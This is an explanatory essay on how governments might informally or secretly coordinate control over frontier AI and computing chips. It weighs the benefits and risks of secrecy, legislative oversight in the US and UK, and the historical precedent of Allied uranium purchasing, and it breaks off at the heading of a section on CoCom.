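# Quiet coordination between governments over frontier AI and computing power

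## What could governments steer together, and what would make it quiet?

Quiet coordination over frontier AI means governments acting together, without a public treaty, to influence how fast the most capable AI advances or who gets it. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. Governments can influence it through informal understandings, unpublished agreements, private letters to companies, or restraint that each side maintains because it expects the other to do the same. Much of the subject concerns one physical input, the computing power ("compute") that trains and runs the models.

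Steering means deliberately changing the speed, direction or distribution of AI progress. A government can steer by slowing progress down, but also by giving university laboratories cheap computing time. Pacing, a narrower term, means limiting how fast the most capable AI advances without stopping it.

### How developers build and run a model

Current AI models are very large networks of simple calculating units. The strengths of the connections between these units, known as weights, determine what a model can do. In pre-training, developers feed the network huge amounts of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers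 in mathematics or code. This stage takes less compute but much more human labour.

The developer then builds the model into a product and releases it. In a closed model, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model.

Running a finished model is called inference. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a popular service gives an enormous number of answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most AI compute already went to inference. The balance is different inside a frontier developer. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, estimates that OpenAI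 used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half to serve its users. Models that reason at length before they answer have increased the computing needed for each request. A shortage of chips therefore limits both what a developer can train and how many people can use the result.

### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI chips, and one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them, mainly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory attached to each chip. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a release price of $34,000 for the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. At that price, a hundred thousand of them cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings and electricity.

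Memory and packaging held back production of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processor, but only about 12% of the output of the most advanced processor factories. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that by May 2026 chip production was limiting the whole AI buildout. New factories take years to build.

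The governments of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have authority over firms that almost every frontier chip depends on, so together they could restrict supply without China's consent. China's main alternative is Huawei, which makes its chips through a separate supply chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. (Export controls require a government licence before a good, technology or service goes to certain foreign users.) Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

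Most AI chips go to a few American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest, so a government can influence them through their suppliers as well as directly. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. A limit on the world's total supply might therefore take some time to slow those developers, since they could outbid other users for a larger share.

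### Which countries have the computing power

On October 27, 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising and was 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news service report. China has about 18% of the chips by number but a smaller share of the compute because it relies on weaker chips.

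*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses an older set of figures that still circulates: 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. These figures rest on a different measure, Epoch AI's count of the performance of large computing clusters in May 2025, so comparing 15% with 10% does not show that China's share fell by a third.

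Neither measure shows who uses the machines. Many can be rented from abroad, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, so a firm in Shanghai may be using a chip in Malaysia. Analysts usually count in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total at about 2.8 million, including rented and smuggled chips, but expressed confidence in that number only to within a factor of ten. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, put the 2026 figure at 4.6 million, of which about 1 million was rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Two governments bargaining over shares of compute would have to start from estimates this uncertain or agree on better ones.

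The totals also grow quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in one year, according to a November 18, 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI also estimates that the record size of a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

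Growth at this rate makes even a mild-sounding limit severe. If some governments froze chip purchases at the present quarterly rate, after one year buyers would be getting about 40% of what they would have bought had the trend continued. Growth would also make any fixed number in an agreement outdated, so the parties would need to keep revising it.

### What governments can do with chips, and with finished models

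Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen researchers that included several OpenAI staff, describe three uses of compute in policy.

Visibility means finding out who is developing what. A government can require cloud companies to check the identity of large customers, or require developers to report big training runs. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set the threshold for reporting a training run at 10^26 arithmetic operations.

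Allocation means changing who gets the resources, for example through subsidies or export controls. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues also tentatively suggest using allocation to influence the overall pace of AI progress. A government or an alliance would buy a large reserve of compute, then adjust how much of it the economy can use.

One proposal for enforcing rules is a chip that can connect at high speed to only a few others, so that a buyer cannot combine thousands of them for one training run. Heim and colleagues noted that no such chip yet existed. A more speculative proposal is a cryptographic "start switch" that several parties would have to operate together to begin a dangerous training run.

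Why work through chips at all, when data, algorithms and skilled people matter as well? Sastry and colleagues answer that large clusters are detectable, that a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object, that computing power is measurable, and that few firms supply it. A trained model scores poorly by comparison: it is a file, and files copy easily. (Chips are still harder to observe than money.)

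The same researchers acknowledge a weakness in this case. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, also spreads abilities cheaply. Heim and colleagues reply that as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the best ones will come from a few well-equipped developers whom governments can reach. That reply supports using compute to control the pace of frontier development, but it gives much less support for using compute to stop existing abilities from spreading.

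Controlling compute is also a poor way to control what people do with a finished model, because a single copy runs on relatively few chips and stolen or published weights could be anywhere. A fourth lever is therefore control over when a developer releases a finished model, and to whom. A government might ask a company to hold a model back for some months, offer it first to organisations that defend computer networks, refuse foreign customers, or keep the weights private. None of this requires counting chips, and it can leave very little trace, since to outsiders a delay that officials requested looks like any other delay.

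Control over access to AI models affects foreign users whether or not their own governments had any say in it. Abecassis and colleagues warn that providers of closed models can restrict, degrade or end service abroad. With an open-weight model, this control works only before publication, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

### How joint, and how quiet

"Joint" and "quiet" are both matters of degree.

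Governments can coordinate loosely or closely. In the loosest form, they adopt similar national rules separately while watching what the others do. In a closer form, one country leads and others follow, perhaps under pressure. Closer still, governments negotiate terms, and each gives something up to get something in return. In the closest form, they pool money, chips or staff in a single project.

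The least quiet agreements are informal but public, such as a joint statement that anyone can read and no court will enforce. They avoid the ceremony and ratification votes of a treaty. Confidential agreements are quieter because officials do not publish the terms, often so that they can bargain without an audience. Classified agreements are quieter still, since disclosing them is a crime and the public may not know they exist. Tacit restraint is the quietest. Governments hold back without a meeting or a text, so there is nothing to leak, although the restraint itself may be visible. One arrangement can combine several of these forms. For example, two leaders might announce a deal while their officials withhold the terms and their intelligence services carry it out in secret.

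A position on one scale does not fix a position on the other, as four invented cases show.

| Invented case | How joint? | How quiet? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching registers: two allies announce that each will make data-centre owners report large clusters of chips. Each then writes its own rule. | Low: similar national rules | Low: informal and public |
| Shared cluster: three governments put chips and engineers into one secret project to find flaws in software. | High: a pooled project | High: classified |
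| Silent pause: two rivals each keep their largest training runs below a certain size. They have never discussed it, and each would resume if the other did. | Low: similar limits, set separately | High: tacit |
| Full grids: two rivals each stop approving large data centres because they are short of electricity. Neither gives the other a thought. | Not coordination | Not coordination |

Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized economies pool their efforts to build frontier models in an openly declared partnership. They cite the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

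The silent pause and the full grids could look much the same in satellite images, since construction slows on both sides in each case. The difference is that in the silent pause, each government would build more if it expected its rival to do so, whereas with full grids neither would change course. Evidence of how a government would respond usually lies in internal deliberations that outsiders do not see, which is a good reason to be cautious about calling any parallel slowdown tacit coordination.

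Secrecy alone does not make an action joint either. A government that secretly sabotages a rival's data centre, steals its model weights or slips faulty parts into its chip supply is steering AI. But this is covert action against the rival, which has not agreed to it and would stop it if it could. If two allies carry out the sabotage together, they are coordinating with each other but not with their target. A private letter from one ministry to one chip company is also quiet but one-sided. It becomes part of a joint action if a second government sends a matching letter because the first one did.

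## What do governments gain and lose by keeping an agreement quiet?

Informal agreements, which range from spoken deals to detailed written ones, are the most common form of international cooperation, according to Lipson's *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991). Lipson gave several reasons why governments choose them over treaties. Governments can reach them quickly and without ratification, which for a US treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. They can also revise the terms later or walk away, and a retreat embarrasses them less because they haven't made a visible national pledge.

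Speed and flexibility matter a good deal for AI. If chip sales kept growing at their recent pace, the computing power sold each quarter would rise more than fifteenfold during three years of treaty talks, making any limit in the first draft useless.

Keeping an agreement quiet weakens the promise. By long convention, a government that signs a treaty stakes its country's reputation on keeping it, which gives the other side a reason to trust the promise. An informal promise is less visible and easier to reinterpret.

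Lipson discusses SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that the United States never ratified. In March 1981 the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did the same. President Reagan's administration argued about that promise for another year before he publicly endorsed it, but he kept criticising the treaty and left unclear which parts the country would observe. By 1984 the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of violations, and the Soviet Union answered with its own accusations. Reagan renewed the promise in 1985 but reserved the right to respond to a new Soviet missile. By then the policy had lasted four years without ratification, though neither side could be sure how much the other had promised.

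Unwritten understandings are vaguer still. The American and Israeli intelligence services cooperate while also spying on each other a little, and it is hard to say how much spying would break the understanding between them. The two countries have signed secret accords, the first in 1951, partly to clarify this. Two governments that quietly agreed to "hold back" on large training runs would have similar trouble deciding whether a run counts if the developer splits it across three data centres, or if it only refines an existing model. A domestic court can fill such gaps in a private contract, but no court does this for informal agreements between governments.

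Governments sometimes go further and set up a standing informal group, which meets regularly and has a shared purpose but no founding treaty or independent staff. Examples include the G20 and the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors agree on standards that each country then puts into its own rules. CoCom, the Cold War committee in which Western governments coordinated export controls, also had no treaty. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011) distinguishes two uses for such groups. An informal group can complement a formal organisation when governments are unsure what the others want or how the world will change. They can try out a common position in the group at low risk and let the formal organisation carry it out. An informal group can also replace a formal organisation when governments want speed, room for ambiguity or weak enforcement.

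Vabulas and Snidal also point out that groups with so little structure struggle with complex issues. This suggests that an informal group could agree on a size limit for computing clusters but would have trouble checking thousands of chip shipments against it, because that work needs permanent staff and secure records.

None of this yet requires secrecy, because governments can negotiate a joint statement in a week, publish it, and revise it the next year. The case for hiding part of an agreement rests on the sensitivity of the information the parties exchange.

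### Why a government may stay silent about cheating

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson describe what they call the disclosure dilemma. Suppose several governments agree to cap the size of AI computing clusters, and one learns from an engineer working abroad that another has secretly built a cluster above the cap. If it publishes the engineer's evidence, the other members can put pressure on the violator. But the violator can then work out who talked, arrest the engineer and hide its next cluster better. Carnegie and Carson call this harm an adaptation cost, because it comes from others adapting to what they have learned.

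The government could publish its conclusion without the evidence, but this rarely works because other governments cannot check the accusation and know that the accuser has an interest in the outcome. It could show the evidence only to close allies, but they may be too few to act. In a nuclear case, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

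A government that detects cheating often says nothing, and the cheating goes on. In 1978 US officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about its nuclear weapons programme. They withheld what they knew, even though they recognised that publicity would help build international pressure. They had reason to worry about what disclosure would reveal. The United States had won a great deal of support in 1962 by publishing its intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba, but a CIA memo the following year warned that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

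Company records create the same difficulty. When the European Union accused South Korea of unfairly supporting its shipbuilders, South Korea refused to hand over details of the builders' costs because it said competitors would benefit. Outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting trade secrets or hiding a violation. An AI developer that had to prove it had stayed below a training limit might have to reveal how it trains its models, and could refuse for the same reason.

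Carnegie and Carson's solution is for a government to give its evidence to an international body, which has a few vetted staff check it and publishes only the conclusion. The body must be able to protect what it receives and have a reputation for neutrality, but its security does not have to be perfect. An official at one organisation told the researchers that member governments expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The members kept using those systems, which still kept nearly everyone else out.

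In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson tested the idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They gathered new data on the intelligence that governments had given the agency and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. When the agency protected intelligence better, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Extra tips alone should have raised that number, so the fall suggests that governments became more reluctant to build such facilities. Because the evidence is historical, other changes in the same years may explain part of these results.

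The dilemma applies well to AI, because the evidence would consist largely of intelligence and company records, the two kinds of sensitive information that Carnegie and Carson studied. The solution applies less well, for several reasons.

The IAEA already had inspectors, member states and a reputation when it improved its security. For AI, governments would have to build or adapt a body that both the United States and China trust. If those two were the only parties, a neutral verdict would also be less useful, because there would be no other members to persuade.

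Evidence about AI may also become outdated sooner than evidence about nuclear programmes. A half-built enrichment plant stays where it is while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks a tip, but a developer can move a training run to another data centre, and a thief can carry off a model's weights on a few disks.

Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that governments with good intelligence would also gain influence, because they choose which violations to report. The United States leads the world in collecting intelligence and has most of the world's AI compute, so the government best able to report cheating would also have the most computing power to hide.

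Finally, the IAEA's existence and purpose are public. The study is therefore evidence for protecting sensitive data inside a public institution, but not for hiding the institution or the rules it enforces.

### Do governments use secrecy to hide wrongdoing?

Secret agreements have a bad reputation largely because of the First World War, when governments used secret treaties to draw others into the war and to divide the spoils in advance. The best known is the Sykes-Picot Agreement, which split much of the Ottoman Empire into British and French spheres of influence. Its exposure still feeds suspicion of Western motives in the Middle East, as a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes. The founders of the League of Nations, and later of the United Nations, wrote rules requiring governments to register their treaties so that anyone could read them.

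Governments still make secret agreements. The United States concludes about a dozen legally binding ones a year, and probably many more that are not binding, according to *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements* (Deeks, 2017). Deeks surveyed the secret US commitments that have become public and found that most concerned intelligence, military cooperation or weapons, while a few were economic.

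Deeks found several motives for secrecy. An agreement may contain classified information, such as how two countries will collect intelligence. Secrecy can also let negotiators be more open with each other. Russia and the United States, for example, might discuss the number and type of their nuclear weapons only in private. A government may also keep an agreement quiet to protect its partner, whose public would see the deal as a surrender or a sign of weakness. More troublingly, governments sometimes hide an agreement because their own voters would oppose it or because it may be illegal.

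Most of the secret commitments Deeks examined were consistent with the UN Charter, the treaty that restricts the use of force between countries. They usually aimed to strengthen a country's ability to defend itself, reduce the risk of war, or promote human rights and other international law. This is evidence against the belief that governments turn to secrecy mainly when they intend to break the rules.

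This answer is limited, as Deeks says, because the worst agreements may never become public. Deeks also judged the commitments against the traditional US reading of the UN Charter, which is a fairly generous standard. The Charter barely addresses who should be able to buy computer chips, so four governments could secretly divide the world's supply among their friends without breaching its rules on force.

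Deeks offers two explanations for the good record. A government planning something unlawful may prefer to act alone, since a partner can leak the plan or change its mind. Deeks (2018), *Introduction to the Symposium on Megan Donaldson*, also argues that foreign ministry lawyers have for decades steered their governments towards lawful agreements, even in secret. Neither safeguard would do much about an agreement that was legal but unwise.

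### What else can go wrong

A government that breaks a secret promise may lose little, because its public reputation is not at stake. But its partner will know, and governments deal with each other repeatedly. In 2013 and 2014 Qatar secretly promised its Gulf neighbours to limit its help to groups hostile to them. It broke the promise, which may have contributed to the quarrel between them in 2017. Secret treaties can also be legally binding. The international lawyer Danae Azaria, whose work Deeks summarises, notes that the injured side can retaliate lawfully or go to some tribunals. And a government that already has a poor record risks little by signing in public, as Lipson observed. These arguments are convincing for allies who need each other regularly, but much less so for two rivals, one of which believes that breaking a single promise would give it a decisive lead in AI.

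Secrecy also cuts governments off from people who might notice their mistakes. This is a serious problem for AI, where even basic figures are uncertain. If officials base a secret limit on a bad estimate, the researchers who could correct it would never see the number. *Secret Reason-Giving* (Deeks, 2019) suggests a partial remedy. Officials who must give reasons to one another, even in a classified setting, tend to make better decisions and face some restraint. But Deeks describes this as only a modest check, and the colleagues who read the reasons may share the same mistake. Governments could do better by giving a few outside specialists access to the figures and paying them to find errors.

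Governments may put pressure on companies without any legal process. The Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* describes how governments can "jawbone" AI companies, threatening them with regulation or the loss of benefits until they change their models. It also lists friendlier cases, such as the voluntary safety commitments that the Biden administration obtained and Britain's agreement with three developers to test their models before release. Outsiders can find it hard to tell a request from a threat. A company that gives in has received no order, so it has little to challenge in court. When two governments coordinate quietly, a company may get similar requests from both without knowing that the governments planned them together.

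Officials can argue that an informal request is faster than a law and that companies often prefer it to regulation. That is reasonable when the company can refuse, but a developer that sells to the government or a chipmaker that needs export licences is in a poor position to do so. One safeguard would be to put every such request in writing, name any legal power behind it, and let it lapse after a fixed period unless the government issues a formal order that a court can review.

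A quiet agreement also affects the countries left out of it. Suppose the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands privately agreed how many advanced chips each part of the world could buy. A university in Kenya would know only that its order kept being delayed, and the Kenyan government could hardly argue against a quota it had never heard of. The four governments would be imposing no legal duty on Kenya, though, and public export controls exclude countries too. The four might add that publishing a ranking of their friends would start quarrels with everyone near the bottom, but that argument is about avoiding embarrassment. Secrecy also has a practical drawback, because governments that want other countries to guard their chips better in return for access need to tell them the conditions.

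Governments can also use informality to keep others out permanently. Vabulas and Snidal note that some use informal groups to block a formal organisation whose decisions they might not like.

Perhaps the most serious objection to a quiet agreement is that it could concentrate power at home. Whoever decides which companies and countries get scarce chips can make or ruin them, and a president or prime minister and a few advisers could hold that power with nobody in a position to object. The best reply is that elected legislators can supervise secret work in confidence, as many already do with intelligence agencies, though how well this answers the objection depends on what legislators find out.

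### What Congress and Parliament learn

The United States has one of the more demanding laws on disclosing international agreements. Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972, after finding that the executive branch had made military agreements without telling it. At first the Act covered only legally binding agreements. Since September 2023 it has also covered non-binding ones that could significantly affect US foreign policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains. Every month the State Department must send Congress the texts of agreements concluded in the previous month, and it must publish most of them within about four months of their taking effect.

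The U.S. government must report binding agreements to Congress even when they are classified. The U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* allows the monthly report to include a classified annex, so the gaps in reporting have other causes.

| Kind of arrangement | Must Congress receive the text under the Act? | Must the State Department publish it? |
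|---|---|---|
| Binding, unclassified | Yes | Usually, though many military agreements are exempt |
| Binding, classified | Yes | No |
| Non-binding and significant, from a civilian department | Yes | Yes, unless classified or otherwise exempt |
| Non-binding, under defence or intelligence powers | No | No |
| Spoken and non-binding | Unclear | Unclear |
| Tacit restraint | No text exists | No text exists |

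The exemption for defence and intelligence could matter a great deal for AI. If the Commerce Department reached an important non-binding understanding with allies about chip exports, Congress would be entitled to the text, but this Act would not entitle it to the text if intelligence agencies reached the same understanding under their own powers. Congress's intelligence committees may still hear of it by other routes. The Act also leaves a gap for spoken deals, because it requires officials to write down binding ones but not non-binding ones.

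The law does apply to AI in practice, since the State Department has reported a non-binding political understanding among several countries on the responsible military use of AI. But Congress receives little explanation with such texts. The department must explain the legal authority for each non-binding arrangement, and it has given the same general statement about the president's power over foreign affairs every time.

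Much of the reporting also comes late. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that the State Department had reported 311 agreements and non-binding instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 of them late. One agreement concluded in November 2024 reached Congress about five months later. At the recent rate of growth, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter rises by nearly half in five months. The department also missed the publication deadline about half the time.

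Of those 311 texts, 88 were non-binding, according to *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (Hollis, 2026). Hollis, who once worked in the State Department's treaty office, says compliance has worsened since the audit period ended. The publisher of *Lawfare*, a magazine on national security law, has sued the department for publishing texts late or not at all, and a federal court allowed the case to go ahead on August 31, 2026. A win for the publisher would help outsiders see agreements that the law already requires the department to publish, but not classified ones.

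Congress can also look for signs of a quiet agreement in how officials apply export controls. An August 2025 law requires the Commerce Department to report every year on its export licensing for certain customers and countries, as Morrison Foerster's *Export Control Transparency Act Signed into Law* (2025) describes. An unexplained run of refusals might lead a committee to ask questions.

British law requires much less of the government. Under a 2010 law, Parliament has 21 sitting days to consider a treaty that needs ratification, and either House can vote against it. The Commons has never done so. Goldsmith (2025) notes in *Treaty scrutiny* that the Lords has done so only once, over the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. The government first made that arrangement as a non-binding memorandum. UK Parliament records that such memoranda fall outside the formal process, so the Lords could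 not vote under the 2010 law until the government made a treaty.

British governments can avoid formal scrutiny of an agreement by putting it in a non-binding document. Goldsmith, who chaired the House of Lords International Agreements Committee, made this complaint in a Lords debate, recorded in Hansard as *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026). In the same debate, the foreign office minister, Baroness Chapman, defended such documents as useful and mostly uncontroversial, but said, "I do not even know how many I have signed." A former trade minister, writing for PoliticsHome, recalled signing dozens, many of them symbolic, and said they were increasingly used for more substantial commitments. In *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster* (2025), the committee called for a central register of the significant ones.

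Legislators can supervise quiet agreements to some extent in the United States, but in Britain this depends mostly on ministers' goodwill. Supervision in both countries leaves out some of what governments might do about AI.

### Which parts have the best claim to secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for the data that governments exchange. An informant's name, a satellite's blind spots or the layout of a company's data centre can cause harm as soon as the wrong people learn of it, and the public can judge an agreement without these details. The IAEA study suggests that protecting such material may even make an agreement work better. The case weakens as the data ages, since a three-year-old list of chip customers, for example, may be of little use to a competitor but of great value to a historian.

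In enforcement, inspectors need to keep the date of a surprise visit secret and investigators need to protect an open case, but most of the reason for secrecy is gone once they reach a finding. Carnegie and Carson's scheme depends on the neutral body publishing its conclusions, because a secret verdict neither puts pressure on the cheat nor warns anyone else. A company that loses a licence should also be told enough of the reason to contest it.

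Governments have good reason to keep terms secret while they are still negotiating, since few will float a concession that may be in the newspapers the next morning. After that, the case for secrecy depends on the term. The exact pattern of purchases that triggers an investigation should stay secret, because a smuggler who knew it could keep orders just small enough to escape notice. Limits that companies must obey, and conditions that other countries must meet to buy chips, work only if those companies and countries know about them.

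The existence of an agreement is the hardest part to justify keeping secret. Some deals between rivals might collapse if either public heard of them, and in those cases a government could reasonably tell only a few senior legislators for a limited time. Beyond that, hiding an agreement's existence prevents most of the checks on it from working. In April 2025, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used the Case-Zablocki Act to demand the text of a non-binding arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the State Department provided it. The senator knew to ask because the Secretary of State had announced the deal.

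## How have governments quietly controlled a key technology before?

Twice in the twentieth century, Western governments tried to keep a technology from the Soviet Union through arrangements they also hid from their own citizens. In the 1940s, the United States and Britain secretly bought up uranium. From 1950, CoCom, a committee with no founding treaty, decided what its members' firms could sell to communist countries.

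### Buying up the world's uranium

President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill agreed at Quebec in 1943 to work together on the atomic bomb. In June 1944 they created the Combined Development Trust to get control of uranium outside American and British territory, along with thorium, which can be turned into bomb material. Its chairman was General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

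Groves first had to find the ore. In a secret survey code-named Murray Hill, staff went through tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, and collected information on more than fifty countries. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). Groves used that account to pay for the survey and the mineral rights.

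The most important mine was Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo, operated by Union Minière du Haut Katanga. Belgium's foreign minister set out the terms of a deal in a letter to the American ambassador in London on September 26, 1944 (Spaak (1944), *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador*). African Metals, acting for the mining company, would sell the Trust ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide. The Belgian government guaranteed delivery, and the buyers promised to help obtain materials for reopening the mine. The buyers also got first refusal on all the Congo's uranium and thorium during the contract and for ten years afterwards. In return, Belgium would share on fair terms in any commercial power they produced from the ore. The last clause made the agreement a military secret.

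The Trust kept buying after the war, and by December 1945 it had two more contracts with African Metals. The company wanted its price tied to gold, which American law did not allow, so Britain accepted a gold clause on its share and the United States paid a 15% premium instead. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* also record efforts to control Portugal's uranium and the thorium-bearing sands of Brazil and of Travancore in southern India. The committee, which supervised the Trust, reaffirmed the aim of exclusive control of all such deposits, wherever they were.

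That month Groves reported that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of uranium output from the countries then producing it, and about 65% of the world's thorium (*The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, 1945). The group's position in unmined ore was much weaker. South Africa had 60% of the large deposits that companies could develop fairly soon, and Sweden had 40%. The group had 35% of the poorest large deposits, which might become usable in ten years if cost did not matter, and Russia and Argentina had the rest. Groves considered complete control impossible. He also judged Soviet ore far inferior, and probably unusable unless the Soviet Union completely disregarded the cost.

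### Who got the ore

During the war, all the Trust's uranium went to the United States. Britain then decided to start its own atomic programme, and in the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* it asked for an equal division of everything received since Japan's surrender. The two governments agreed in July 1946 to split new ore equally. Britain was soon piling up uranium that it could not yet use, while the American programme ran short. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* records Prime Minister Attlee's complaint that the Americans cooperated on raw materials, where they gained, but much less on the technical information that Britain wanted.

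The United Nations Charter made a settlement harder because, American negotiators argued, the governments would have to register a revised agreement with the UN. The negotiators also worried about the effect on the UN's talks about international control of atomic energy. In January 1948 the parties avoided a formal agreement by recording their terms in the minutes of a committee meeting. The United States would get all the Congo's output for two years, and Britain would give up most of a stockpile of about 3,200 tons. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told a congressional committee that the British delegation had arrived with cabinet instructions not to ship a single pound of the stockpile. Britain received technical information in nine areas, though less than it had hoped.

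The allies quarrelled over a scarce resource despite the secrecy, and the stronger one got most of what it wanted. Governments that secretly pooled AI chips could expect similar arguments as soon as one of them ran short.

### What the Americans got wrong about Soviet uranium

The Trust succeeded in supplying the American bomb programme. In 1947 the United States obtained 1,440 tons of uranium concentrates from the Congo, 137 tons from Canada and none from its own territory, according to The Conversation's *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre*. The Trust was much less successful at keeping uranium from the Soviet Union.

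American analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium ore. In the winter of 1946–47, reports from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, suggested otherwise. The plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviet Union, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure can separate uranium metal from its ore, and nothing outside a nuclear programme required so much of it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that the quantity implied the Soviet Union could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the CIA's analysts acknowledged that the calcium suggested two large reactors, but concluded that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore to run them.

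A year later the CIA told President Truman, in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), that it had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves. The agency still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. According to a State Department note accompanying a new estimate in July 1949, about four-fifths of Soviet uranium production was outside the Soviet Union, mainly in Saxony and Czechoslovakia. Groves had mentioned neither place in his 1945 letter. The note gave mid-1950 as the earliest feasible date for a bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949.

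The Soviet Union was short of good ore and often had to use ore with only 1% or 2% uranium, while the United States had nearly all the ore that contained 50% or more. The Trust therefore probably made the Soviet bomb more expensive and may have delayed it somewhat. But Groves had thought Soviet ore might be usable if Moscow was willing to pay enough, and it was. Because the analysts were confident that uranium was scarce, they also dismissed the best evidence that the Soviet Union had found enough.

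### How the uranium deals became known

The Soviet government learned some of the Trust's secrets early from Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent who was first secretary at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948.

Congress found out later. In early 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the American programme from the army, told a British diplomat that the law required it to report the Trust to Congress. *Memorandum by the Chairman-Designate of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal)* refers to the Trust by its code name, "Insecticide". On May 12 Acheson, a senior State Department official, told Congress's atomic energy committee that the Belgian agreements existed and how long they would last. *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Belgium* (Acheson, 1947) records that the briefing left out quantities and prices.

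In Belgium, only a few top officials knew the text of the agreement, but business executives had already worked out the main points from their knowledge of the Belgian economy, according to Gullion (1947), in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Spaak told the Americans that everybody knew where the ore went and that only the length of the agreement was still in doubt. In the telegram *The Ambassador in Belgium (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, Kirk (1947) passed on Spaak's view that the mystery would do more harm than good, and a request to consider publishing the text. Washington preferred silence because it expected the Soviet Union to use the contracts as propaganda in the UN talks.

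By August 1947, Spaak had publicly confirmed that Belgium had made its uranium available to the Allies and that the arrangement was still operating, as Time's *Atomic Age Pure Science* reported. In February 1948, Belgium told the Soviet Union that it could not sell uranium to the Soviets because of its agreement with the United States and Britain, according to the State Department (1948).

The governments had kept the existence of the Belgian deal from the public for nearly three years, and they kept the details secret for longer. In August 1949 Belgium's next prime minister told parliament that no secret treaty on uranium existed, a denial that relied on calling the arrangement an "agreement" rather than a treaty. In 1955 a British minister was still refusing to disclose the financial terms (Hansard, 1955).

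### A committee without a treaty

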